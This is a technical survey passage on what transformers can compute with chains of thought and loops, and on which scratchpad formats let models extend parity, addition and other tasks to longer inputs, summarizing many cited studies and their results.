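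The sum is awkward to compute because attention returns averages rather than totals. Position 3 appears as 0.3 after 10 steps and as 0.15 after 20. Merrill and Sabharwal get around this with layer normalization, which transformers already use to rescale vectors. If x is the position and i the number of steps, they rescale the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) to length 1. The result depends only on x, and two of these rescaled vectors are equal only when they stand for the same position. The construction needs attention that can put all its weight on the best match, and normalization that can act on part of a vector.

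Li and colleagues also trained models on S5. Models that answered directly mostly had an accuracy of about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote out the partial results did well even with few layers. A third group was trained to predict the partial result at each input position but didn't write the results out. These models also did poorly, so the benefit of writing did not come from the extra labels alone. The experiments test what a network can represent, not whether it has learned a general rule. The researchers trained separate models for each length and scored the writing models on predicting the tokens of a correct transcript, not on producing their own.

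More steps keep adding power beyond this point. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that, for any reasonable number of steps r(n) that is at least n, r(n)^(1+ε) steps solve strictly more problems than r(n) steps for any ε > 0. For example, some problems can be solved with about n^2.01 steps but not with about n². Unlike the lower bound for S5, this result does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

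The number of steps also depends on what kind of machine the transcript imitates. A Turing machine must move along its tape one cell at a time to reach a distant cell, whereas an ordinary program can access it directly. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) simulate ordinary programs directly. A sorting algorithm that takes about n log n operations then needs about n log n steps, multiplied by a small power of log n. They achieve this by letting the network widen slightly as the input grows, passing vectors instead of tokens between steps, or adding a recurrent layer.

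### Loops

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a looped transformer can recognize any regular language using about log₂ n loops for an input of n symbols. A block of 8 layers runs ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, and 9 more layers follow. That makes 89 layers for 1,000 symbols and 169 for a million, with the same weights in both cases.

This is the same tree of updates that Liu and colleagues used, but their version needed different weights for each input length. In the looped version, each pass through the block computes which positions are active, using a method for integer division that Merrill and Sabharwal built from transformer layers.

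So log n loops are enough for S5, but log n written steps are not, unless TC0 = NC1. A loop updates the vectors at every position, whereas a written step adds a single token. Widening the network can't replace looping, because a fixed-depth pass stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially. If theorists are right that parallel computation can't greatly speed up some problems in P, then log n loops can't solve everything in P.

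Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that T loops can simulate T written steps. They describe writing as a kind of loop that produces one new token per iteration. A looped transformer can instead produce vectors, and several per loop. In their experiments, networks added 32 three-digit numbers, a length included in the training data. A one-layer network looped 12 times got 99.6% of the sums right. A 12-layer network without loops got 100%, with about 12 times as many parameters, and a single layer without loops got practically none.

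A model can also combine writing and looping. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, construct a transformer that runs L loops for each token it writes. This shortens the transcript by a factor of L without reducing the number of machine steps the model simulates. They assume that the model's memory already holds the input in a suitable arrangement. Transcript length is therefore not a reliable measure of how much serial computation a looped model has done.

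### Where loops win and where writing wins

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) treats a computation as a graph of small operations. A transformer that writes can work through the graph one operation at a time, so it needs about as many steps as there are operations. A looped transformer can carry out all the operations on one level of the graph at once, so it needs only about as many loops as there are levels. Computing the parity of 1,024 bits by combining pairs takes 1,023 operations but only 10 levels.

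They prove that (log n)^k loops solve exactly the problems in TC^k, a class like TC0 except that the circuit depth can grow like (log n)^k. The same number of written steps can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). They prove this limit by cutting the transcript into stretches of log n tokens, each of which a constant-depth circuit can handle by trying all the possibilities. Loops can therefore solve more problems than written steps at each of these step counts if each class is really larger than the one before, which is again a standard but unproved assumption.

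The assumptions in this comparison favor loops. The network can grow polynomially wider with the input and use different weights for each input length. Xu and Sato also count steps rather than arithmetic operations, although a loop recomputes every position while a written step computes one new position and reuses stored results for the rest. They argue that a loop and a written step still take similar time, because reading stored results leaves much of the hardware idle.

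In their experiments, the models had to compose 64 elements of a non-solvable group (S5 and A5 are examples). A looped transformer scored 0.8% with 4 loops and 100% with 6, which is log₂ 64. A transformer that wrote its steps scored 0.8% with 16 steps and 100% with 32. On a graph task, where the model had to tell whether a path connects two points, the looped transformer scored 99% with 6 loops, while the one that wrote its steps scored 88% with 32 steps and 100% with 64.

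Writing has the advantage over looping when a task calls for randomness. A model that samples its tokens, instead of always choosing the most likely one, can use them as coin flips to run a randomized algorithm. The loops between two output tokens are deterministic. Xu and Sato's example is approximate counting, such as estimating how many variable settings make a logical formula true. The estimate must fall within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true number with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

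They prove that polynomially many sampled steps can do this for some problems where polynomially many loops can't. For this result, they assume that randomized algorithms can solve some counting problems of this kind that deterministic ones can't. State tracking needs no random choices, so this advantage doesn't apply to parity or S5.

### A parity program that only counts

Many of the constructions for written steps use an idealized attention that puts all its weight on the best matches. Real transformers use softmax, which spreads some weight over every position. *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves its results for softmax using C-RASP, which also links them to length generalization.

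Parity, which has no C-RASP program in a single pass, has a short one with written steps. Write #1 for the number of ones in the input and #T for the number of times the model has written the token T so far. Renaming Jiang and colleagues' symbols, the rules are:

```
If the last symbol is an input bit:
    write T if #1 > 0
    write E if #1 = 0

If the last symbol is T:
    write T if #1 − 2·#T > 0
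    write E if #1 − 2·#T = 0
```

Each T removes two ones. E means "even" and ends the run. If no rule applies, the run ends without an E, which means the number of ones is odd.

| Input | Ones remaining before each step | Transcript | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 1 | 2, 0 | T E | even |
| 1 0 1 1 | 3, 1, −1 | T T | odd |
| 1 1 1 1 | 4, 2, 0 | T T E | even |

C-RASP can't divide by two, but it can subtract two and compare the result with zero, and the transcript records how many times it has done so. The program is correct at every length, but it doesn't use the automaton's step rule. On the input 1 0 1 1, for example, the transcript is T T, which contains none of the automaton's running states.

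The same method works for any counter machine, which has a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can. The transformer writes a token for each move the machine makes, and works out the value of a counter from how often each move appears in the transcript. Softmax transformers that can write without limit are therefore Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation, at least for inputs where the order of the symbols doesn't matter or is always the same.

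Counting alone loses the order of the input, and Jiang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program with written steps can recognize palindromes. A special encoding of relative positions removes this restriction, but the construction has the model write filler tokens until the length of the text, as a binary number, encodes the input. For an input of 100 symbols, that takes more than 10^30 tokens.

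### What the idealized learner leaves out

Jiang and colleagues also extend Huang and colleagues' guarantee to written steps. For each length i, an idealized learner sees every input of up to i tokens with its correct transcript, cut off where the two together reach i tokens. It picks a transformer that reproduces all of these transcripts, preferring simple ones. If the task has a C-RASP program with written steps, as parity does, then once i exceeds some length N₀, the transformer it picks is correct on inputs of every length.

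This setup is far from real training. Like Huang and colleagues' learner, this one is given every short input and always finds a simple transformer that fits, whereas gradient descent, the usual training method, may settle on something else. The theorem gives no value for N₀, so we can't use it to work out whether training on 50 bits is enough. The transcripts also come from a program that someone has already found, and the guarantee doesn't cover other ways of writing out the same task. Finally, the theorem's transformers use step functions in their feed-forward parts and attention that sharpens as the input gets longer, neither of which is standard.

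Even so, the experiments are encouraging. Jiang and colleagues trained models to write out the moves of counter machines. The tasks included recognizing prime numbers and checking multiplication, but not parity, and the inputs represented each number as a row of identical letters. After training on inputs of up to 100 symbols, the models were at least 99.7% accurate on inputs of 201 to 300 symbols.

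### What a model can express and what training finds

Sometimes training comes close to what the theory allows. In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers without loops on A5, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations. They measured how far into a sequence the best model of each size stayed at least 95% accurate. Each doubling of this distance took about 4.8 more layers, compared with 4 in their construction. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven permutations to it. The models had seen sequences of these lengths in training, though, so the result doesn't show whether they could handle longer ones.

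One layer that counts would be enough for a transformer to compute parity in a single pass, but trained transformers fail on inputs not much longer than those they saw in training. A proof that no suitable weights exist, however, holds for every training method. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the formal results to trained models a central challenge for the field.

Looped transformers may be hard to train despite their theoretical advantage. Zhou and Lu conjecture that a model will struggle to learn steps it takes between tokens, because next-token prediction gives no direct feedback on them. Xu and Sato trained their chain-of-thought models on the steps of explicit algorithms, and they needed a curriculum to train their looped models on some tasks.

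A single network that writes out intermediate steps can implement several correct programs for the same task. For parity, it could write the running state after each bit or remove 1s in pairs. Either program counts as a solution in theorems about expressiveness, but the two make different demands on attention. Writing the running state requires finding the next unread bit at every step, while removing pairs requires only counts. The transcripts in a model's training data largely determine which program it learns.

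## Which scratchpads teach a rule that extrapolates

The first scratchpads for transformers copied how people work on paper. Models that learned to imitate them did well at the lengths they had trained on, but often failed on slightly longer inputs. Several later formats work on much longer inputs, even though they use the same simple rules for each step. The formats differ mainly in how the model finds the next symbol it needs and how much of the earlier text it can use.

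### Written addition and program traces

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits, then tested them on nine and ten digits. Models trained to answer directly failed completely on these longer sums at every size. With a scratchpad, accuracy on them rose steadily as the models got larger. Writing out the steps therefore did help models add longer numbers than they had trained on, but the test went only two digits past the training data.

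A scratchpad also gives the model more to learn from, since it contains every carry. To test whether this explained the gain, Nye and colleagues first trained models with the scratchpad, then trained them to answer directly. The scratchpad training made no significant difference, so the benefit seems to depend on writing the steps at test time.

They also trained a model with 137 billion parameters to execute Python programs by writing a trace, which lists each line as it runs, followed by the current values of the variables. If a loop doubles v twice, starting from 6, the trace contains v = 6, v = 12 and v = 24. The state is the set of values, and the step rule is the effect of one line of code. On small synthetic programs, traces raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5%. On human-written programs, the model at first did worse with traces than with direct answers (5% of problems solved against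 10%) because it had only 374 problems to learn from. After training on traces of many more programs, it solved 26.6%.

The model sometimes reached the correct output through incorrect steps. With 374 training problems, 24.6% of the runs ended in the correct output, but only 6.7% had an entirely correct trace. With the largest training set, the figures were 46.0% and 41.9%, so the gap narrowed with more data. These results are little evidence about length, though, because the test excluded problems whose traces did not fit into 512 tokens and did not measure longer runs separately.

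### Parity with the states at the end

Anil and colleagues tried scratchpads on parity and variable assignment. For parity, the model reads the whole string of bits and then writes the running parity after each one, with 1 for odd. Given 1 0 1 1, it should write 1 1 0 1 and then answer 1. For variable assignment, the model reads a short Python program whose variables are all true or false and reports the value of the last one. Before answering, it copies each line into the scratchpad and adds a comment with the variable's new value.

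On both tasks, the fine-tuned models were nearly perfect at the training lengths but failed at longer lengths in much the same way as models without a scratchpad. For parity, the training strings had up to about 20 bits and the test strings up to 40.

In the parity format, the step rule is easy but the right bit is hard to find. To write the fifth state, the model needs the fifth bit. Since the whole input comes first, that bit lies n tokens back in a string of n bits, and a model trained on 20-bit strings has never had to look back 30 tokens. Anil and colleagues padded the strings so that this distance was always the same, which helped but did not solve the problem.

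They had more success without fine-tuning. They gave a 128-billion-parameter model a few worked examples in its prompt, with parity retold as a story about people who either flip a coin or leave it alone. From examples with only a few flips, the model could work through 20 flips with accuracy well above chance. Adding fine-tuning to these prompts improved parity further, and errors per step then stayed roughly constant along the scratchpad. Worked examples in the prompt gave no such advantage on variable assignment, which the model did poorly before fine-tuning.

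Each step of the coin story repeats a number and a name from the question, as in "(5) After Hillary flips, coin turns to heads". The model can therefore find the next flip by its label instead of its distance. Bare strings of bits have no labels. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because the prompted model could also draw on what it had learned from ordinary English text.

### Favouring the most recent tokens

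The scratchpad that Liu and colleagues used removes the search altogether by placing each state directly after the bit that produces it. For 1 0 1 1, the text reads:

1 odd 0 odd 1 even 1 odd

The model writes only the states, and the test procedure supplies the bits between them. Each time the model writes a state, the two preceding tokens are the previous state and the new bit, which are the inputs of δ.

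This arrangement alone did not improve length generalization at all. As Liu and colleagues point out, the model can ignore the states it has written and find the same shortcut as before, for example by counting the ones. They therefore added a recency bias, which lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. If the penalty is r per token, a token d places back has its weight multiplied by

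e^(−rd)

With r = 0.5, a bit 20 tokens back gets about 1/22,000 of the weight it would get without the penalty. This makes counting hard, because counting needs equal weight on every bit, but it hardly affects the step rule, which needs only the last two tokens. In the extreme case, the model would see only the current state and symbol, which would force it to iterate.

After training on strings of 40 symbols, the model with both the scratchpad and the recency bias kept perfect accuracy on parity and nested brackets up to 128 symbols, the longest length tested. It is slower, though, because it needs one pass per symbol.

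The format suits inputs that arrive one symbol at a time, but a sum or a question usually arrives in full, so the model has to go back to it for each new symbol.

### How much a model must take in at once

Before a model can extrapolate, training has to find some solution at the original length. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure of how hard this is, called the globality degree. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so it needs something that beats guessing by at least a little before it can improve on it. The globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that together give such a hint, for someone who also knows how often each token occurs in the input (the histogram). Formally, it is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

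I(X[S], histogram of X; Y) ≥ 1 / n^c

Here X is the input, n is its length, Y is the answer and c is a constant. I is the mutual information, which is zero if the chosen tokens and the histogram give no information about the answer. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as n grows.

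Parity of a whole string is easy by this measure, because the histogram contains the number of ones. This fits the finding that single-pass models learn parity at their training lengths. Parity of only the first half of the string is harder, because the histogram counts bits from both halves together, and one unseen bit in the first half can flip the answer. Abbe and colleagues put the globality of this task at n/2.

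Their main example is a graph task. The input lists links that join 2n points into either one ring or two equal rings, and the model has to decide whether two given points lie in the same ring. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. A model with 10 million parameters could not learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7.

They prove that such a barrier exists for a variant with one or three rings. In this variant, each part of the input represents a permutation of three objects, and the model must determine whether all the permutations together leave the objects in their starting order. With only three objects, a constant-depth shortcut is possible, so weights that solve the task exist. But a transformer with random starting weights treats all positions alike, so if it could learn the task for one order of the permutations, it could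 learn it for any order. The answers for different orders are almost uncorrelated, so no adjustment of the weights helps with more than a tiny share of them, and training gets no usable signal.

Liu and colleagues did get single-pass models to learn S5, but they trained them with a target after every symbol. The targets near the start of a string are easy, which probably helped training get started. In the ring task, Abbe and colleagues found that adding smaller rings to the training data made the larger ones learnable, which they attribute to easy examples lowering the globality.

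Letting the model write freely does not remove the barrier. Abbe and colleagues call a scratchpad "agnostic" if the training data contain no targets for it, so the model has to learn what to write from the final answers alone. They prove that training with such a scratchpad fails for the variant with one or three rings and conjecture that it fails for every task of high globality. Training favors a useful first token only if the following steps turn it into a right answer, and at the start of training they don't. The theorem covers only networks with random starting weights, so a pretrained language model, which can already write sensible steps for many tasks, might still improve from final answers alone.

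A scratchpad is "educated" if the training data include a target for every step. The difficulty then depends on the step with the highest globality, which is the number of tokens from the input and the text so far needed to get a hint about the next token. Each step of a running parity needs two, the previous state and the next bit. Writing out the running parity therefore lowers the globality of finding the parity of the first half of an n-bit string from n/2 to 2, and models that did this learned the parity of the first 200 bits in strings of 400.

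### Learnable steps that stop too early

A model can learn steps with low globality, but it may learn them in a way that only works for the number of steps seen in training. Abbe and colleagues showed this with a version of the ring task in which the input always had 24 points. The scratchpad records each point on a walk along the ring, which starts at the first point and ends when it reaches the second point or returns to the start. These walks took 6 steps in training and 12 in the test.

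The model quickly learned to solve the training walks perfectly but failed on longer ones. The input was no longer than in training, so unfamiliar positions in the question can't be the cause. But each step could draw on all the earlier ones, so the model could have tied its behaviour to the number of points it had already written.

The "inductive" scratchpad takes this possibility away. If Q is the question and s[k] is the k-th state, every state has to come from the same function g:

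s[k] = g(Q, s[k−1])

This is the same equation as the automaton's, with the whole question in place of the next symbol. Abbe and colleagues enforce it in two ways. The first uses an attention mask to hide every earlier state except the last one, and restarts the position numbers with each state so that it always appears to come directly after the question. The model's input at the twelfth step then has the same form as at the second. The other, which has the same effect, splits each training example into separate pairs, with the question and one state as the input and the next state as the target. With this format, the model also handled the longer walks.

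### Parity and addition written inductively

For parity, the model needs to know which bit comes next without seeing how many states it has written. Abbe and colleagues solve this by storing a pointer in the state. They also scatter the bits at random over a fixed number of slots and leave the others empty. With eight slots, numbered from 0, the string 1 0 1 1 could look like this:

```
input      _ 1 _ 0 1 _ _ 1

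state 1    [1] 1, 1
state 2    [3] 0, 1
state 3    [4] 1, 0
state 4    [7] 1, 1
state 5    [8] _, 1     end: odd
```

Each state contains a slot number, the bit in that slot and the parity so far. To write state 3, the model takes slot 3 and parity 1 from state 2, finds the next filled slot, copies its bit and flips the parity to 0.

The experiment used 60 slots. A model with about 10 million parameters trained on strings of up to 30 bits and generalized to 50 or 55 bits, depending on the random starting weights. Abbe and colleagues generally count a length as learned if the median run gets more than 80% right. They report that Zhou and colleagues had gotten a model to generalize from 30 to 50 bits by putting a letter in front of each bit as a label. That scratchpad lists the labels of the ones and flips a sign after each. For example, 1 0 1 1 becomes a1b0c1d1 and the steps are +a−c+d−, where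 the final minus means the number of ones is odd.

The gaps matter a great deal in the pointer format because even a short string can have a bit in slot 52, so the model sees that slot number in training before a longer string uses it. The test extends the number of bits and steps but not the range of positions, and a string of 61 bits would not fit. How a model numbers positions matters for other parity scratchpads too. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) trained on lengths of 10 to 40 and tested on lengths up to 200, and its results were much worse with two other numbering schemes than with its own.

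For addition, Abbe and colleagues tried two formats. One uses random gaps and pointers, as for parity, and went from 10 digits in training to 18. The other brings the digits to the model. Here it is for 29 + 57, with spaces and the word "carry" added for readability:

```
question   ab$29 + cd$57 =   $wxyz   carry 0
state 1    9ab$2 + 7cd$5 =   6$wxy   carry 1
state 2    29ab$ + 57cd$ =   86$wx   carry 0
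answer     86$wx
```

Random letters pad each number to a fixed width, and a dollar sign marks where its digits begin. At each step, the model adds the last character of each number and the carry. It then moves those two characters to the front of their numbers and puts the new digit at the front of the answer. The run ends when both numbers end in a dollar sign, and the answer is whatever comes before the dollar sign in the last line.

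In this format, the question is the first state, and later steps can't access it. The digits to add are always in the same place. Sums of up to four digits already contain all 200 entries of the addition table, and models trained on them typically generalized to 26 digits. Some runs reached 30, the full width. The gain is much larger than with pointers, but the question has to be written in an unusual way.

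### Traces that imitate a Turing machine

A Turing machine changes at most one cell of its tape at a time, so each tape is a near copy of the one before. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, turn this into a general recipe for scratchpads. At each step, the model writes out the whole tape again with a small edit. In their notation, 29 + 57 becomes:

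29+57 | 2j+5h(1,6) | c+f(0,86) | 86

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits the model is adding at that step. The brackets contain the carry and the answer so far. In the next line, the marked digits are gone. Since any algorithm can run on a Turing machine, any algorithm has a scratchpad of this kind.

Hou and colleagues trained a transformer with 150 million parameters from scratch, using an attention scheme in which some heads see only the nearest few tokens and others see everything but get no position information. They got these results:

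| Task | Training | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | up to 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | up to 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplication by a three-digit number | up to 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Gradient descent for a small linear model | up to 50 data points | 80 data points | over 95% |

A 100-digit sum takes about 100 steps, and the whole answer has to be right. An accuracy of 98% therefore means roughly one error that makes the answer wrong in every 5,000 steps. In the gradient descent task, the model updates two weights once per data point, and Hou and colleagues accept small rounding errors. Models trained to give the final weights directly did much worse.

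The scratchpad for a 100-digit sum runs to about 16,000 characters, but the model is given only the last 500 tokens at each step. For most of the run, the original question is outside this window, so the model has to work from the last few lines. The window has a similar effect to the mask in the inductive scratchpad, although Hou and colleagues present it as a way to generate long texts without training on long contexts.

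To copy a line, a model must keep its place in it. Hou and colleagues prove that a short RASP program can keep its place by matching the last few tokens, as long as no group of that length occurs twice. Random numbers usually meet this condition, since only about one in 220 random 100-digit numbers contains a repeated group of six digits. But a number like 111...1 consists entirely of repeats, and accuracy on random sums is almost no evidence of how well a model handles such numbers.

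Hou and colleagues have weaker evidence that their method is universal, as their title claims, than that it works for arithmetic. They generated ten random Turing machines and trained a model on each. The models were almost perfect on tapes two to three times as long as those in training, but they had to predict only a single step from a random starting point. The researchers acknowledge that errors could build up over a full run, and that some of their results are not robust because accuracy sometimes drops soon after the training length.

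### Two results from 2026

The size of each step also matters. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained models with about 10 million non-embedding parameters on all four basic operations. The first division scratchpad had the model guess large multiples of the divisor. Training for 20 times as long raised accuracy on addition and subtraction to 100%, but division stayed at 8%.

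Kasliwal then switched to ordinary long division, one digit at a time. For 3024 ÷ 6, the model takes 30, writes 5 with remainder 0, brings down the 2, and so on. The state carried from one step to the next is the remainder, so dividing by 6 takes a table of 60 entries (six remainders times ten digits). Accuracy on division rose from 4.0% to 86.7%. The order of the training material changed at the same time, so the new format may not account for the whole gain.

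Multiplication still failed, even at lengths seen in training. The model got the partial products right, but the scratchpad then required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step. Accuracy was 0.00% on four-digit operands, which the training data did not contain. This is unsurprising given the addition format, which splits 482 into 400, 80 and 2. A four-digit number needs a thousands term, which no number in the training questions had.

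Even when a format follows the usual procedure, a model may learn the steps in a different order. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits and tracked each digit of the answer during training. The models learned the highest digit first and the lowest last, although carries move from the lowest digit to the highest. Making the models write the lowest digit first slowed learning without changing this order.

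Only the first digit of a sum correlates with a single digit of the input. The others show no such correlation until the carry out of their column is known. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the first digit with a random one in the training data, the models hardly learned the lower digits. This resembles the reasoning behind globality, where training starts with whatever gives the first hint, whether or not a person would start there. Zhao and colleagues report that training on scratchpads does not remove the problem.

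### What the successful formats share

In the scratchpad formats that extrapolate well after training on short examples, the model repeats one small operation and can find the inputs for that operation in the same way at every step.

| Format | Where the next symbol is | Earlier text the model can use | Training length | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Anil and colleagues | n tokens back | all of it | about 20 bits | fails |
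| Parity, Liu and colleagues | the latest token | mostly the last few tokens | 40 bits | perfect up to 128 |
| Parity, Abbe and colleagues | next filled slot after the pointer | question and last state | 30 bits | 50 to 55 |
| Addition with shifts, Abbe and colleagues | end of each number | last state | 4 digits | 26 |
| Addition, Hou and colleagues | end of each number | last 500 tokens | 50 digits | 98% at 100 |

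Limiting how much earlier text the model sees is a common way to get extrapolation, but not the only one. The model trained on Jiang and colleagues' counter-machine transcripts extrapolated even though it used all of the earlier text, because it only had to count how often each move occurred. The coin story, which used numbers and names to mark the place, also worked without a mask on earlier text.

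A good format leaves the model much less to learn. For parity, the model must learn four table entries and how to find the next bit. For addition, it must learn 200 entries and some copying. The designer supplies the algorithm and the order of the steps, and in the inductive scratchpad the mask guarantees that each state depends only on the question and the previous state. Success on longer inputs is therefore good evidence that the model has learned the step rule, but not that it would have found the algorithm by itself.

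This also limits how useful such scratchpads are. Abbe and colleagues note that anyone who can compute the correct steps for the training data could usually give them to the model. They suggest that a model trained on many tasks in the inductive format might learn to use it on new ones, but leave that to future work.

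## Why chains of thought still fail on longer inputs

At each step in a chain of thought, the model has to find the previous state and the next symbol in a growing text, then apply the step rule to them. The best evidence suggests that the lookup often fails first.

### Losing the place after the 20th bit

Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, separated the two jobs by changing where the bits are and leaving the step rule alone. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 350 to 560 million parameters on the parity of 10 to 20 bits, then tested them on up to 60 bits. For 1 0 1 1, with 1 for odd, their three main formats look like this:

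```
standard       1 0 1 1 = 1 1 0 1
interleaved    1 1   0 1   1 0   1 1
labelled       fox 1 tin 0 map 1 hen 1 = fox 1 tin 1 map 0 hen 1
```

On longer strings, the standard format was hardly better than answering directly, while the interleaved and labelled formats gave perfect results up to 60 bits. With the interleaved format, as with Liu and colleagues' scratchpad, the model doesn't have to search for the next bit. In the labelled format, it can find the next bit by matching a random word, and the words change with every example.

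The researchers also estimated which tokens influenced each output while a model worked through 40 bits. In the standard format, the model lost track of the current bit immediately after the 20th output, where its training lengths ended. With labels, the right tokens continued to influence its outputs.

Labels helped only if each one identified a single bit. The models failed when every bit had the same label, when ten color names repeated in a cycle, and when the labels in the scratchpad did not match those in the input. They also failed when the labels were the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, because the label 21 never appeared in training.

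Recurrent networks handle the step rule well. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026), an LSTM that reported the running parity after each bit was perfectly accurate at twice the longest training length. When it had to read the whole string before writing the parities, it did little or no better than chance. The rule was the same, but the network now had to recall every bit from memory.

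The same study tested whether transformers learn one method for all lengths. It measured how many examples a model needs to learn every length up to a maximum, and compared this with the total for separate models that each learn one length:

sharing factor = (sum of examples for separate models) / (examples for one joint model)

A model that reuses one step rule should need much less data to learn all the lengths together than to learn each one separately, since practice at one length helps with the others. For sums modulo 5, transformers that wrote out their steps needed about 3.6 times as much data to learn the lengths together (a separate-to-joint data ratio of 0.28). All these lengths were in the training data, so unfamiliar positions can't explain the problem.

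### What gradient descent teaches a small transformer

Most of the guarantees for written steps assume an idealized learner. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, instead analyze gradient descent itself, on a transformer with one layer and no position encoding. (This is not the group that studied C-RASP.)

Their task gives the model a list of updates in which every state has a name. Here is a small example with six states, 0 to 5, and addition modulo 6:

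```
updates    b = a + 2    c = b + 3    d = c + 4
answers    a = 1    b = 3    c = 0    d = ?
```

To write the value of d, attention has to fetch the update that uses c and the answer that gives c. The feed-forward part then computes 0 + 4 = 4. During training, the feed-forward part first learns the step rule from problems with a single update, which contain nothing irrelevant. Attention then learns the lookup from problems with two updates.

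The feed-forward part does the same calculation however long the list is, so success on longer problems depends on the lookup. Softmax attention always gives a little weight to irrelevant items, and this adds up. Suppose each irrelevant item gets w times as much weight as the two relevant ones combined. With m irrelevant items, the share of attention that goes to the wrong places is

mw / (1 + mw)

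| Irrelevant items | Share wasted if w = 0.001 | Share wasted if w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 20 | 2% | 50% |
| 100 | 9% | 83% |

Both models might solve every short training problem, but only the one with w = 0.001 would have much chance of solving a problem with 100 irrelevant items. Training tends to focus attention on the relevant items, which Huang, Wen and colleagues call "attention concentration". How concentrated attention becomes depends on the kind of update.

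In the example above, only "+4" takes 0 to 4. A group of updates is called simply transitive when exactly one update takes any given state to any other. The updates in parity are also simply transitive, since only "flip" takes even to odd. If attention fetches the wrong update in these tasks, the answer is usually wrong, so training corrects the lookup. The theorem guarantees that a model trained on one and two steps of such a task stays accurate up to a length of about d^c, where d is the vocabulary size and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

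Now suppose the state is the position of a ball under one of five cups, and each update rearranges the cups. If the ball is under cup 1 and the correct update swaps cups 1 and 3, the ball ends up in position 3. An update that moves cup 1 to position 3, cup 3 to position 5 and cup 5 to position 1 also puts it there. In total, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements do. A model that fetches the wrong one of these 24 still gives the right answer, so training does less to sharpen the model's attention. For tasks like this, the theorem guarantees success only at twice the training length.

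In the experiments, models trained on lists of five updates were almost perfect on lists of 160 when the updates were additions modulo 6. When the updates were rearrangements of five objects, the models were accurate only up to a small multiple of the training length, and their attention to the correct update weakened as the list grew.

Lucky mistakes seem to be only part of the explanation, though. A randomly chosen wrong update gives the right answer one time in five in the cup task and one time in six in addition modulo 6, because the same number may appear twice in the addition task. That is a small difference for such a large gap in results. Another factor, according to Huang, Wen and colleagues, is that the feed-forward part learns to respond much more strongly to the update than to the current state in the cup task, which makes it harder to balance attention between the two. The theorem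 also doesn't rule out such models going beyond twice the training length.

### Training on self-written solutions

If a model can reliably handle twice its training length, it can write its own training data for that length. Huang, Wen and colleagues trained a model on problems with five rearrangements and their correct answers, then had it solve problems with ten. They trained it on those solutions and repeated the process for 20 and 40. The final model was almost perfect at 160, although the researchers had provided correct answers only for problems with five.

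The proof works because doubling the length at most doubles the share of wasted attention. If that share starts small enough, the model's solutions at the new length are still correct, and training on them reduces the share again. In this setup, the process can repeat until there are no more names for the states.

The idea came from experiments by Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. They first trained a model to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the lowest digit first. In each round, the model solved 50,000 problems that were one digit longer than before, then trained on its own answers. It reached nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits, even though nobody had checked the answers it trained on.

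Training a model on its own answers failed on multiplication and mazes because wrong answers from one round became training targets in the next, and the errors accumulated. Lee and colleagues addressed this by filtering the answers by length and by majority vote. These filters don't need the correct solution, but they can't guarantee that the answers they keep are right.

### Giving matching digits the same position number

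Another approach is to build the lookup into the position encoding. Normally, each token gets its own position number, but in position coupling, tokens that belong together share one. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, combined this with scratchpads. For the parity of 0 1 0 1, their text and position numbers are:

```
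token       0 1 0 1 = 0 1 1 0
position    2 3 4 5 1 2 3 4 5
```

The next bit always has a position number one higher than the last token's, whether the string has 4 bits or 100. As in the work of Liu and colleagues, the numbers are shifted at random during training. The highest position number available still limits how long a problem can be.

Without a scratchpad, models failed just past the training lengths, as in earlier studies. With a scratchpad, models using two of the three common position schemes tested worked up to about 35 bits. With both a scratchpad and coupling, the model was nearly perfect up to 100 bits.

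Adding a long list of numbers is harder because the model has to find both the right number and the right digit within it. Cho and colleagues give each token two position numbers, one for each purpose. The scratchpad contains the running totals, written backwards, so 57 + 48 + 96 becomes:

057+048+096=000>750>501>102

To write a digit, the model only has to combine a digit of the previous total with a digit of the next number, plus any carry. The attention maps are consistent with this. Each head attended to at most a fixed number of tokens, whereas a model that added eleven numbers without a scratchpad attended to eleven positions at once.

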